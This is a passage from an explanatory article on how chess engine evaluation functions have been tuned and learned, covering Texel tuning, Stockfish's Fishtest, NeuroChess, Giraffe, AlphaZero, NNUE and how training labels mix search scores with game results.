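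The labels are crude because every position in a lost game counts as lost, even those from before the losing mistake. On average, about 140 positions share one result. The method relies on large numbers to average out such errors.

### Weights that stop matching their names

Most tuned weights look reasonable to a chess player. 3DKingdoms' *Automatic Tuning & Learning for Slow Chess Blitz Classic* reports that a tuner's first values were usually close to the ones its author had set by hand, and that they made sense relative to each other.

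Some of Texel's weights stopped measuring what they were meant to measure. Österlund found that a white queen on b7 in the middlegame carried a penalty of 128 centipawns, though b7 is not generally a bad square for a queen. His explanation, which he had not tested, is that a queen usually gets there by taking a "poisoned" pawn, and the opponent is about to win a pawn back. So the weight was meant to measure how good b7 is for a queen, but it measured how games tend to go after a queen takes that pawn. This improves the average prediction but produces a large error whenever a queen reaches b7 for some other reason. Österlund suggested adding a specific rule for poisoned pawns, which would have required a person to identify the missing concept.

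Other values were stranger. A white king on b8, on Black's back rank, earned a bonus of 200 centipawns in the middlegame. The term for winning a pawn race was worth only 157, although it was meant to apply only when one side could queen a pawn and the other could not. Österlund did not investigate the causes. White kings rarely reach b8 in the middlegame, so a few unusual games may have set that bonus. Deep Thought's team had the same worry about rare terms and no longer tuned all its weights together.

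Österlund's main concern was that a feature can correlate with winning without causing it, as ice cream sales correlate with drownings. He also saw that results depend on who is playing. A bishop and knight can force checkmate against a lone king, but the technique is difficult. If an engine can't do it, its games with that ending will all be draws, and tuning on those games will make the evaluation function score the ending as a draw.

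A better fit to results can make an engine play worse. Koziol, in *cursed parameters in Texel tuning*, describes several weights that reduced the prediction error but made his engine weaker in test matches. But a term for threatened queen checks always helped in matches and made no difference to the fit. He guessed that such threats occur too often for the side that is losing. Jon Dart, another engine author, replied that matches of 1,000 to 4,000 games were too short to be conclusive, but agreed that nothing really replaces testing in games. Álvaro Begué, who outlined a similar tuning method in *How Do You Automatically Tune Your Evaluation Tables*, also planned to check the new weights by playing many games.

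### Fishtest

Stockfish's developers made that check compulsory for almost every change that affects play, and volunteers run the games on their computers through Fishtest. Fishtest uses a sequential test, which can stop at any time, because a bad change can often be detected early and playing a fixed number of games would be wasteful.

For a new idea in fast games, the test compares two hypotheses: that the change adds nothing and that it adds 2 Elo. The unit is a variant of Elo that keeps the share of draws from affecting the length of a test. As games finish, Fishtest calculates how much more likely the results are under one hypothesis than the other. It stops when the ratio reaches about 19 to 1 either way, which appears in the logs as a value near 2.94 or −2.94. According to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, the calculation treats games in pairs, which substantially reduces the number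 of games needed.

A change that passes in games of about ten seconds a side must pass again at about a minute a side, and the maintainers may still reject it if it adds too much code. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* also forbids contributors from combining several ideas in one test. The announcement of Stockfish 15, which already used a neural network, reports that the developers tested nearly 13,000 changes and kept the best 200. It puts the number of games played at roughly a billion in a year.

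Fishtest can also set the weights. Stockfish's early tuning often kept the shape of a human-made table. Chessprogramming Wiki's *Stockfish's Tuning Method* describes adjusting only two numbers per table, one that shifts every value and one that stretches them. Fishtest now uses simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), an algorithm that adjusts many weights directly.

Suppose the mobility weight is 10 centipawns. SPSA plays a pair of games between a version with 12 and a version with 8. If the version with 12 wins one game and draws the other, the weight moves up slightly, perhaps to 10.1. The algorithm varies all the chosen weights in the same games, each up or down at random, and the random effects tend to cancel over thousands of games. Unlike Texel tuning, SPSA adjusts weights to win games rather than to predict results, but it needs far more computing. It also works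 poorly for terms that rarely affect a score.

### Deleting terms

However good a human idea sounded, a term that had passed its test could still be removed later if someone showed that Stockfish played as well without it. In a simplification test, a contributor removes some code and Fishtest checks whether the engine becomes weaker. The standard is easier to meet than for an addition, because the contributor only has to show that the change does no noticeable harm, not that it helps. Chessprogramming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists the current hypotheses for simplifications as a loss of 1.75 Elo and a gain of 0.25.

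In 2018, two parts of the evaluation dealt with pinned pieces, which cannot move without exposing a more valuable piece. One was in the king-danger calculation, and the other was a rule about pinned pawns in ThreatByRank, which the developers deleted a year later. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20181014-1815* (2018) records that a contributor removed the pawn rule and raised the king-danger weight to compensate. The simpler version won 24,299 fast games and lost 24,356, then won 15,514 slower games and lost 15,511. It passed, although it lost slightly more games than it won overall.

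Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20180927-1918* (2018) describes two parts of the passed-pawn evaluation that seemed to offset each other. Removing either one alone failed the test, but removing both passed. Testing only single removals would have made each part look necessary, when it may have been needed mainly to correct the other.

A useful term can look worthless because its weight is out of date. Contributors' attempt to simplify a term for hindering passed pawns led Stéphane Nicolet to try a different version. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20180727-1323* (2018) records that he removed part of the calculation and doubled the bonus, which made the engine stronger. He suggested that whenever a deletion passes testing, developers should consider whether the term's weight has gone "out of tune with time" as the rest of the engine changed.

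By then, Stockfish had few weights left that let a person adjust a whole chess concept. In 2014, the developers removed the settings that let users change evaluation weights because, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20140601-1137* (2014), users could do little with them except weaken the engine. Two years later, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20160207-2100* (2016), a contributor removed the remaining overall weights for pawn structure, passed pawns, space and king safety, and spread their effect over the individual terms. To give king safety more weight, a programmer would now have had to change many separate numbers.

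## Why did learned evaluation replace handcrafted evaluation?

By 2018, developers could use game results to set the weight of any term in Stockfish's evaluation, and a test could show that a term was useless, but a person still had to think of every term. A neural network doesn't need people to supply the terms. It takes a position as a list of numbers, computes many weighted sums of them, applies a nonlinear function to the results (for example, setting negative ones to zero), and repeats this until a single score remains. The nonlinear function lets the network respond to combinations, such as a knight near a king that has lost its pawns. A plain weighted sum misses these combinations unless someone adds a term for them.

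Researchers tried this in chess in the 1990s, more than twenty years before it reached the strongest engines.

### NeuroChess

Thrun's *Learning to Play the Game of Chess* describes NeuroChess, which learned its evaluation from the results of games. It used temporal-difference learning, adjusting each prediction towards the one made two half-moves later. The networks' inputs were still 175 human-designed features, provided by the computer chess researcher Hans Berliner.

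Thrun worried that learning from results alone would take too many examples. If a program loses its queen to a knight fork, in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once, it cannot determine from the result alone that the queen's position mattered and the number of weak pawns didn't. He therefore trained a second network on 120,000 expert games to predict how such features would change over the next two half-moves, and used it to estimate which ones mattered.

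NeuroChess played 2,400 games against GNU Chess, a free program, with both searching to a depth of two. It won 316, or 13 percent. When GNU Chess searched to a depth of four, NeuroChess won 11 of 2,400. NeuroChess used GNU Chess's own features as inputs in these tests, so its weakness was in how it had learned to combine them.

NeuroChess's network took about a hundred times as long to compute as a simple weighted sum. That can't explain the 13 percent, because both programs searched to the same depth regardless of time. In a timed game, though, NeuroChess would have done even worse.

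Like Samuel's checkers program, NeuroChess risked making its scores agree by giving every position the same score. To prevent this, Thrun made it learn twenty times faster from final positions than from other positions. Corrections from the final result still reached the opening last, and NeuroChess played openings very badly.

In one game, NeuroChess moved its queen to the centre of the board within three moves. Thrun traced this to the grandmaster games in its training data. Grandmasters put the queen in the centre only when it is safe there, so a central queen correlated with winning. Texel's tuning later produced the same kind of error with a queen on b7. More self-play fixed the problem in NeuroChess, but self-play required search and therefore much more computing, and Thrun's experiments already took up to two weeks on as many as 20 workstations.

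### Giraffe

Two decades later, *Giraffe* (Lai, 2015) removed most of the human concepts from the inputs. It described a position with 363 numbers, which recorded where each piece stood, how far the queens, rooks and bishops could move in each direction, and the lowest-valued attacker and defender of every square. They included no judgement of pawn structure or king safety. Human knowledge still influenced the inputs indirectly, because Lai compared possible inputs by how well a network could use them to imitate Stockfish's handcrafted evaluation.

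Giraffe started with only the values of the pieces. Lai took five million positions from games between computers, made a random legal move in each, and had Giraffe play itself for 12 moves from there. The random moves supplied the variety that KnightCap's self-play had lacked. Training used about 175 million positions and took 72 hours on a machine with 20 processor cores.

Lai tested Giraffe on 1,500 positions with themes such as control of open files, where the right move depends more on judgement than calculation. Its score rose from about 6,000 to about 9,500 out of 15,000 points, and Lai considered its evaluation comparable to those of the top engines. However, some of that comparison gave Giraffe up to a second per test position and the other engines a tenth of a second, so that it could examine as many positions as they did.

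No engine gets that allowance in real games. Giraffe, using a second network to choose which moves to explore, played at about the level of an International Master, far below the best engines. KnightCap had already faced the same problem. According to Lai, it easily beat top engines when they searched no deeper than it did, but it was weaker than they were under tournament conditions.

### AlphaZero

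DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, avoided the speed problem by changing the search and the hardware along with the evaluation. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which started with random weights and was given only the rules. Its network receives the placement of the pieces over the last eight positions, along with details such as castling rights. It outputs the expected result and a probability for each possible move.

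AlphaZero uses its network's move probabilities and position evaluations in a method called Monte Carlo tree search. The search repeatedly follows a line of moves from the current position, favouring moves that have a high probability, have scored well so far and have been tried less often. The network then evaluates the new position at the end of the line. A move's value is the average evaluation of the positions examined after it, whereas minimax would use the score at the end of the best line.

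AlphaZero trained for nine hours on 44 million games of self-play. DeepMind generated the games on 5,000 tensor processing units, chips that Google designed for neural networks. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. When playing, it examined only 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million.

The researchers reported two main matches against Stockfish 8. The second is in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*, December 2018).

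| | 2017 match | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per player, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's hardware | 64 processor threads | 44 processor cores |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's score | 64 percent | 57 percent |
| Equivalent Elo lead | About 100 | About 52 |

### Was the match fair?

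Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, called AlphaZero's 2017 result against Stockfish "not particularly meaningful" in a statement that Pineta reposted in *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*. Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into deciding when to spend extra time on a move, and a fixed minute per move made that work useless. The version was also a year old and ran on more threads than anyone had properly tested. The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) carried a similar complaint about the time control and added that AlphaZero was built to play that way.

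Another complaint was that Stockfish had only one gigabyte of memory for its hash table, which stores positions it has already searched. In the forum thread *SF was more seriously handicapped than I thought*, a user tried to reproduce the shortage on a smaller scale and found that enough memory added 43 Elo over 1,000 games. The newest Stockfish was over 40 Elo stronger than version 8 in fast games. Together, these gains come close to AlphaZero's 100-point lead, but they don't simply add up, and gains measured in fast games tend to shrink in slower ones, as the forum user acknowledged.

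The 2018 match addressed most of these objections. Stockfish could now manage its own time, as chess24 reported, and its 44 cores matched the hardware of the Top Chess Engine Championship, which it had won in 2016. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6, a margin far too large to be luck. Its lead was about half as large as before, perhaps partly because longer games produce more draws. AlphaZero also beat a January 2018 development version of Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book. It beat Stockfish 8 even with a tenth of the thinking time.

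The two programs still ran on different hardware. AlphaZero used four TPUs and 44 processor cores, and Stockfish could not use TPUs at all. In *AlphaZero*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) compare the speed of one TPU to that of a high-end graphics card, but there is no agreed way to equate such a chip with a number of ordinary processors. The match therefore showed that AlphaZero was the stronger system on the machines DeepMind chose, but not which program made better use of the same machine.

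We also can't tell from the match which of AlphaZero's differences mattered. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes it as a general learning approach beating programs that relied on chess-specific heuristics, but AlphaZero differed from those programs in its evaluation, search and hardware. In the 2017 paper, Silver and colleagues suggested that the search was important because a network makes occasional large errors. Suppose White can choose among ten positions that are all worth 0, and the network overrates one of them by 200 centipawns. Minimax will pick that position and return +200, while an average over all ten gives only +20. If such errors had held networks back, networks needed a new kind of search.

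### A network for an ordinary processor

In 2018, the Japanese programmer Yu Nasu introduced NNUE, short for "efficiently updatable neural network", for shogi, or Japanese chess. The design showed that an engine could use a neural network and keep the fast minimax search of traditional engines, because the network is quick enough to run inside it.

The first version in Stockfish describes each piece by its kind, its square and the square of a king. There are 64 squares for the king, 10 kinds of other piece (five for each side) and 64 squares for that piece, which gives

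64 × 10 × 64 = 40,960 inputs

Each input is either on or off, and no more than 30 are on at once for a given king, because a game starts with 30 pieces besides the kings. The first layer turns them into 256 sums based on White's king and another 256 based on Black's. Each sum works like a set of piece-square tables, with a separate table for every square the king might occupy. A white knight on f5 can therefore count for more when Black's king is on g8 than when it is on c8. Training sets these values, but pairing every piece with a king is a human judgement about what matters in chess.

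This first layer contains more than 10 million weights, nearly all of the network, but the engine rarely has to recompute it in full. When a knight goes from g1 to f3, one input switches off and another switches on for each king. If a sum is 120, and its weights are 7 for a knight on g1 and 15 for a knight on f3, the new sum is 120 − 7 + 15 = 128. Updating all 512 sums takes 1,024 additions and subtractions, while rebuilding them from 30 pieces would take about 15,000. A king move takes more work because it changes every input tied to that king, so the engine must rebuild 256 of the sums.

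The remaining layers have 32, 32 and 1 outputs and need about 17,000 multiplications. They use small whole numbers, and a modern processor can multiply dozens of them at once. The design suits search because each position differs from the one before it by a single move.

Stockfish's developers added NNUE on August 6, 2020, after programmers ported it to the engine. They trained the network to reproduce the scores that moderately deep searches gave to millions of positions. Stockfish's announcement reports two tests against the classical evaluation. With one processor thread, the network gained 92.77 Elo over 60,000 games, winning 24,193 and losing 8,543. With eight threads and twice as much time, it gained 89.47 Elo over 40,000 games. The developers normally use Fishtest, their testing system, to look for improvements of about 2 Elo.

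These tests are much better evidence about evaluation than AlphaZero's matches, because both sides used the same search on the same kind of processor. They also reflect how much the network slows the search. Stockfish typically searches about half as many positions per second with the network as without it, and still plays better. In the forum thread *The future of computer chess*, a user reports that Stockfish 17.1 searches about 35 percent as many positions per second as Stockfish 6, which had a handcrafted evaluation.

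### Removing the classical evaluation

For the next three years Stockfish contained both evaluations. The developers stopped improving the classical one but kept using it in positions where one side was so far ahead in material that a quick, rough score was good enough. They also hoped its human concepts would suggest further inputs for the network or improvements to the search.

Stockfish's developers removed its handcrafted evaluation in the summer of 2023. *Remove classical evaluation*, the note accompanying the change, says that the hoped-for inputs and improvements never came. The old evaluation made up about a quarter of the code and had become unimportant to the engine's strength. The developers ran three tests of 100,000 games each.

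| Test | Wins without it | Losses without it | Change in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24,916 | 25,592 | −2.35 |
| Second | 25,010 | 25,512 | −1.74 |
| Third | 25,673 | 26,162 | −1.70 |

The margins of error were about 1 Elo, so the loss was real. An ordinary simplification with these results would probably have failed on Fishtest. The developers accepted the loss because it was small and seemed likely to shrink in longer games, and because it left them with a lot less code to maintain.

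Stockfish 16.1 was the first version without handcrafted evaluation, according to Stockfish's release notes. Stockfish 16 is sometimes given as the first, but it still had handcrafted evaluation. Version 16.1 also introduced a second, smaller network to score easily decided positions quickly, which was the last job the handcrafted evaluation had done.

### Human terms, data, computing power or search?

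Stockfish lost about 2 Elo without the handcrafted terms, so they had at worst become redundant and were not removed for making the engine weaker. The failure to find new inputs for the network also suggests redundancy, but less strongly, since nobody can show that a useful input doesn't exist.

Adding data did little for an evaluation built from human terms, because a fixed set of terms leaves only so much to adjust. Torrecillas's refit of Deep Thought's evaluation to far more games made no measurable difference to the engine's strength. NNUE's first layer alone has thousands of times as many weights as Texel's evaluation had, and with enough examples those weights can record patterns that nobody has named. Extra data and freedom from human terms therefore worked together, and Stockfish's gain of about 90 Elo doesn't show how much each contributed.

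The effects of computing power and programming are easier to separate. Carlini (2026), in *Could a modern chess engine on a Pentium have defeated Kasparov*, ran old and new engines on a 200 MHz Pentium Pro, a processor released in 1995. The older engine was the 1996 version of Crafty. Notarianni (2026), in *Con l'AI un Pentium del 1996 potrebbe battere Kasparov a scacchi*, identifies the newer one as Stockfish 17.

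| Engine | Machine | Elo at 1 second per move | Elo at 10 seconds per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafty, 1996 version | Pentium Pro | 1999 | 2383 |
| Crafty, 1996 version | Modern desktop | 2614 | |
| Crafty with modern search and an NNUE network | Pentium Pro | 2718 | 2974 |
| Stockfish, adapted to the machine | Pentium Pro | 2846 | 3109 |

At one second per move, a modern computer improved the old Crafty by 615 rating points, and modern programming added 719 points on the old computer. Carlini therefore credits programming with 720 points of the total gain of 1,335. The margins of error range from 34 to 97 points, so hardware and programming contributed roughly equally.

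Stockfish reached a rating of 3180 on the Pentium Pro with 30 seconds per move. Carlini estimates that it would reach about 3300 at the pace of a classical game, well above Kasparov's rating of just under 2800. The 3300 figure is an extrapolation, because one old machine can't play enough slow games to measure it.

The 720 points come from both better search and better evaluation. Hippke's earlier experiment, in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, helps separate the two because it used Stockfish 8, which had no neural network. Hippke estimated that Stockfish 8 played at about 3,400 Elo under tournament conditions and about 3,000 with the computing power of a 1997 desktop. He also estimated that it would match Kasparov when running on a processor sold in 1994.

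Carlini rates the best engines for ordinary 1996 computers at about 2300 Elo. Hippke's figure of 3000 suggests that two decades of better search and better-tuned handcrafted terms added about 700 Elo before engines used networks. Carlini's 3300 is about 300 higher, but that gain reflects several more years of work on search as well as the network. These differences are rough because the two men used different machines and test conditions, but most of the improvement since 1996 that came from programming seems to have happened while engines used handcrafted evaluation.

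Carlini's results also suggest that 1990s computers could have run a network like NNUE during play, since it worked on a Pentium Pro. Training one would have been harder. At one second per position, a single Pentium Pro would have needed five and a half years to score as many positions as Giraffe trained on. A laboratory with a hundred of them could have done it in about three weeks, although training the network would have taken additional time. The lack of a design like NNUE may therefore have delayed learned evaluation as much as the lack of computing power did.

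## Do the strongest engines learn from final results or from scored positions?

Stockfish, which now tops the engine championships, learns mainly from scores attached to single positions, though its developers no longer rely on people to produce those scores. AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and learned from the results of its own games, but also partly from its own search. Its win over a program that relied heavily on human judgement therefore doesn't show that supervising outcomes works better than supervising steps.

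### AlphaZero and Lc0

After each game of self-play, AlphaZero's training program labelled every position with the final result. The network learned to predict that result from any position, so training on outcomes taught it to evaluate individual steps.

The network's other output, the probability of each move, was instead trained to match how often the search had explored that move. This gives each position its own label without waiting for the game to end. Lc0 copied this design. In October 2018 Cyanogenoid (2018), a member of Lc0's development team, argued in *Understanding Training against Q as Knowledge Distillation* for using the search to train the position's score as well.

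The proposal involves two possible labels for a position. The label z is the result of the game, and q is the average evaluation from a search of, say, 800 positions. If the search gives White an expected score of 0.60 and White goes on to lose, z is 0 and q is 0.60. Cyanogenoid favoured using both, and cited work by developers at the software company Oracle that suggested averaging them, which here gives 0.30.

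The case for q is based on distillation, which means training one model to reproduce the outputs of a stronger one. A network that explores 800 positions before answering is stronger than the same network answering at once, so the network can be trained on the results of its own search. Cyanogenoid tested ordinary distillation on a collection of games played by computers. A small network trained on the games alone had an error of 1.591 in predicting moves, and a much larger one had 1.496. When the small network was trained on the large one's outputs instead, its error fell to 1.546, which closed nearly half the gap. When the two networks were the same size, distillation sped up early training but left the final error about the same or slightly worse.

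There were two reasons to keep training on z, the game's final result, as well as on search values. A network that learns only from its own searches can end up with badly wrong evaluations, because each round of training reinforces the errors of the last. A search of 800 positions also misses anything beyond those positions, while the game's result reflects everything that happened afterwards.

### The lambda setting in Stockfish's trainer

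Stockfish's training program mixes the same two ingredients. It converts the search score into an expected result and then calculates

target = λ × (expected result from the search) + (1 − λ) × (result of the game)

In the running example, a score of +70 centipawns corresponds to an expected result of 0.60 on the Elo curve. If a search gives that score but White loses the game, and the weight λ (lambda) is 0.75, the target is 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.45.

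| Lambda | Target if White lost | Target if the game was drawn | Target if White won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (search score only) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.575 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 0 (result only) | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |

Setting lambda to 1 in Stockfish's trainer leaves the final result out of the target, whereas in temporal-difference learning it corrects each prediction all the way to the final result.

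The setting has changed several times. Early instructions in the forum thread *Stockfish NNUE* used 0.5. Gary Linscott, who was helping develop a new trainer, noted in *Pytorch NNUE training* (2020) that every run so far had used 1.0. Linscott later reported a bug in the game results recorded in the training data, which made any run with a lower value suspect.

By July 2022, Stockfish was lowering lambda from 1.0 at the start of training to 0.75 at the end, according to its *Update default net to nn-3c0054ea9860.nnu*. The change wasn't widely known. In *NNUE — Newbie Questions* (2022), Jon Dart reported using 0.75 for his own engine, Arasan, but believed recent versions of Stockfish used 1.0.

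Sobczyk's *Basic training procedure (easy train.py)* (2024) gives a recipe with the same lambda range, which he describes as close to the one for Stockfish's main network. It trains a network in two stages of 600 and 800 rounds, with 100 million positions per round. Halfway through a stage, lambda would be about 0.875 and the target in the example would be 0.525, so the game's result has only a small influence. Those were the documented values in March 2024. Stockfish 18 and 19 came from newer recipes, whose settings may differ.

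Game results can affect training even when lambda is 1. Sobczyk (2022) explains in *Basic training procedure (train.py)* that the trainer randomly skips some positions whose score disagrees with the game's result. This helped with some datasets, usually ones that included Lc0 data.

### Who scored the positions?

The first training scores came from searches. Stockfish's August 2020 announcement, *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, doesn't specify which evaluation function those searches used, but it was almost certainly the handcrafted one at first. The early instructions started with random weights, so Stockfish had no trained network to score the first positions.

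Even so, the network learned to predict the score that the handcrafted terms would give after a search, rather than the score they gave the current position. Suppose the terms give a position +70 centipawns, but a search finds that Black can win a pawn by force, and the terms give the resulting position −30. The label for the original position is then −30. The network's input is only that original position, so it has to learn which features tend to precede such a loss. Once trained, it replaces the handcrafted terms in the engine, and the engine's searches use better scores.

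Stockfish can become stronger than its scored training positions alone would allow, because it adds a new search on top of the network and its developers can use the stronger engine to score the next set of positions. A newcomer in the forum thread *On the design of NNUE and possible ML approaches for evaluation* doubted training on scored positions because a network "cannot become better than the dataset allows", which is a reasonable worry about a network used without search.

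Repeating the cycle should weaken the influence of the original terms, though some errors would survive. In a fully blocked position, for example, even a deep search returns the handcrafted evaluation's mistaken score, and the network learns it. If that score is 0.60 and the game ends in a draw, which counts as 0.50, a lambda of 0.75 would lower the target only to 0.575.

In June 2021, Stockfish adopted a new default network trained on self-play data from Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), according to *Dev Builds » 20210614-0724* (JWmer, 2021). The network gained 3.6 Elo (±3.3) in 10,000 fast games, then passed a test of slower games with 685 wins and 545 losses. In *The importance of open data* (2021), the Lc0 project welcomed the change because it had released its data under an open licence so that others could use them.

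Connor McMonigle writes in *NNUE training set generation* that Lc0 supplied the labels for most of the positions used to train Stockfish 14. Another user in that thread adds that the best recent networks had also trained on positions where the immediate evaluation disagreed with the result of a search. Österlund had made his largest gain in Texel by restoring similar positions.

Accounts of Stockfish's training are often out of date. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues write in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) that the network in Stockfish 16, released in 2023, learned from an earlier Stockfish that used human heuristics. This fits the networks of 2020, but by July 2022 the developers were using mostly Lc0 data, with some of Stockfish's own. The handcrafted terms may still have influenced later networks, because the developers usually retrained an existing network. Sobczyk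 reports that Lc0's data worked better for improving a network first trained on easier-to-generate data than for training one from scratch, which gave the developers a practical reason to retrain.

Lc0's role has since grown. The release notes for Stockfish 18, from January 2026, mention more than 100 billion positions of Lc0 evaluation data. For version 19, later the same year, Stockfish's developers used hundreds of billions of positions and rescored all of them with a strong Lc0 network, so that every label came from a consistent source. Version 18 gained up to 46 Elo over its predecessor, and version 19 gained up to 44. These gains didn't come from the data alone, since both versions also had new human-designed inputs, and version 18 had a heavily refined search.

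Stockfish therefore learns from step-level scores that derive largely from the final outcomes of Lc0's self-play games. People choose the data, the inputs and the value of lambda, but they don't score the positions.

### Noise and bias

Stockfish's developers could in principle train only on game results, without the teacher's scores. But as in Texel's tuning, all of the roughly eighty positions in a game would then have the same label, including those from before the losing mistake.

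Errors of this kind are noise and tend to cancel over many games, but a teacher's errors may not. A teacher that overrates mobility does so in every position with extra mobility, so more data from it repeats the mistake.

Suppose White wins half the games from positions like the running example and loses the rest, so the correct expectation is 0.50, while the teacher always gives 0.60. The teacher's bias, b, is 0.10. A single result is off by 0.50 in one direction or the other, so its variance, v, is 0.25. If the training target averages over n independent games, its typical error is

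√(λ<sup>2</sup>b<sup>2</sup> + (1 − λ)<sup>2</sup>v/n)

| Games from similar positions | Results only (λ = 0) | Mixture (λ = 0.75) | Scores only (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The biased teacher is a much better guide than the results of one game, but the results of a hundred games are a better guide than the teacher. In between, a mixture beats both. The best lambda falls from 0.96 for one game to 0.71 for ten and 0.20 for a hundred.

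The documented recipes still put most of the weight on scores, even though this reasoning suggests that hundreds of billions of positions should favour results. One likely reason is that chess positions rarely repeat after the opening. The network therefore has to learn from similar positions, and the finer the distinction it needs to draw, the fewer relevant games there are. Positions from the same game also share one result, so eighty of them provide far less information about results than eighty games. A strong teacher may also have a much smaller bias than 0.10.

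Results can be biased too, because they depend on the moves played afterward. Self-play programs often choose some moves at random for variety, and a random blunder can decide a game. In the thread *Leela data publicly available for use*, one network trainer had found that a lambda of 0.7 worked best on another dataset. Networks trained on Leela's self-play data were weaker, and raising lambda to 1.0 narrowed the difference to 20 Elo. The trainer guessed that random moves had made the results less useful, but admitted that the comparison had several flaws.

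### Position values, move values and imitation

A step-level label can take several forms, and Ruoss and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, compared three. They took positions from human games on the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 score them, with 50 milliseconds for each score. Then they trained transformers, the kind of network used in language models, on one of three targets:

- the value of the position
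- the value of each legal move in the position
- the move that Stockfish liked best, with no value attached

A model trained on position values picks the move that leads to the worst position for the opponent. None of the models searches any further.

Ruoss and colleagues compared the three versions using a small model with 9 million parameters. They measured how many chess puzzles each version solved and ran tournaments between them. In each tournament, they set the Elo rating of the version that imitated moves to zero.

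| Training target | Puzzles solved | Elo, same number of games | Elo, same number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move values | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |
| Position values | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Imitation of the best move | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

The advantage of training on move values disappeared when every version trained on 40 million labels. Move values had seemed clearly best when the number of labels wasn't equal. A position has about 30 legal moves, so a million games yield 1.6 billion move values but only 55 million position values.

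Imitation stayed about 250 Elo behind, an expected score of only about 18 percent against either of the others. Ruoss and colleagues think this is because the label identifies the best move but not whether the second-best was almost as good or lost the queen. They suspect that training on Stockfish's preferences over all the moves would close most of the gap, but they didn't test it.

The experiment compared different kinds of step score and did not use game results as targets, so it can't show that supervising steps works better than supervising outcomes. It does suggest that the amount of information in the labels matters a great deal, though the choice of positions mattered even more. Each distinct position normally appeared equally often in training. When common positions appeared as often as they do in real games, the share of puzzles solved fell from 83.3 to 49.9 percent.

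The models also had a flaw that came from how the researchers converted Stockfish's output. Stockfish reports a forced checkmate as a number of moves, but the researchers turned all of these into a 100 percent chance of winning, so a mate in three and a mate in five got the same score. In one game the model passed over the faster mate, and in general it could switch between winning plans until it drew or even lost. The researchers had to let Stockfish choose the move in such positions.

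The largest model, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people. In the researchers' tournament, it rated about 400 Elo below the Stockfish searches that had supplied its labels. The researchers thought a model trained this way was unlikely to play much better than the engine that labeled its training data, which is the limit the forum newcomer had worried about. Stockfish's network exceeds that limit only when combined with a search.

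### Games as the final test

Whatever the labels are, training minimises a loss, a number that measures how far the network's predictions are from them. In November 2020 Linscott's group had networks about 80 Elo weaker than Stockfish's best. When they measured Stockfish's best network with their own loss function, it had a worse loss than their weaker networks. Linscott concluded that the loss was correlated with playing strength but did not represent it.

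Better labels did not reliably help either. The group had been training on scores from searches five plies deep. When they trained a network from scratch on a billion examples scored at depth 20, which should have been far more accurate, it played much worse. Linscott thought such a deep search found things the network couldn't learn to predict from the position alone. Ruoss and colleagues got a milder result when they gave Stockfish ten times as long to score each move, which made no clear difference to how many puzzles their model solved.

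Sobczyk warns in the instructions that loss values aren't comparable when the data or the loss function changes, so developers then have to test the networks by having them play games. Two runs with identical settings can differ measurably in strength. Occasionally, training produces a damaged network that plays significantly worse, and its loss doesn't show the damage.

Stockfish's developers still play games to decide whether to adopt a new network. In August 2026 they tested one that needed fewer resources to train and gave better evaluations but ran more slowly. *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (tony, 2026) records that it failed in fast games, with 97,403 wins and 98,082 losses. It passed when the limit was positions searched instead of time, and it passed two tests with much longer thinking times, winning 36,650 games to 36,248 and 18,989 to 18,641. The developers adopted it after about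 900,000 games in all.

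## When does a human heuristic limit strength?

Stockfish's developers no longer use human rules to score training positions, but they still design the network's inputs by hand, and new hand-designed inputs helped make the two latest versions stronger. Human chess knowledge therefore doesn't always limit an engine's strength. It does so mainly when programmers use it in a role where nothing else in the system, such as deeper search, further training or test games, can correct its errors.

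### A draw that was really a win

In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a way for a king and knight to hold out against a king and two bishops. The knight stands on b7, or the matching square near another corner, with its king beside it. Chess books treated this as a draw for more than a century. In 1983 Ken Thompson, who had helped build the chess machine Belle, computed an endgame tablebase for these pieces by starting from finished positions and working backwards. He found that the bishops usually win. They can force the defender out of the setup, although winning the knight can take up to 66 moves. (The longest wins exceed the 50-move limit, so those positions are still draws in tournament play.)

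A tablebase contains no human opinion, so it provides a direct check on expert judgement. Ordinary search could not have exposed this mistake, because it would have had to look more than 130 plies ahead (66 moves by each side). If a programmer in 1980 had written the accepted view into an engine, the damage would have depended on how the engine used it.

### A prescribed way of choosing moves

Mikhail Botvinnik, an electrical engineer who was world chess champion for most of 1948 to 1963, tried to make a program that chose moves the way a master does. According to FIDE's *Mikhail Botvinnik*, he wanted it to use general principles to select which moves to examine, because early Soviet computers were too weak to examine them all.

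His program, Pioneer, looked for trajectories, the paths a piece could take to attack a target. It added the counter-trajectories of defending pieces and grouped the pieces involved into zones. It then searched only moves that belonged to these plans and aimed to win material within a set number of moves. The Chessprogramming Wiki describes the resulting search tree as extremely narrow but deep.

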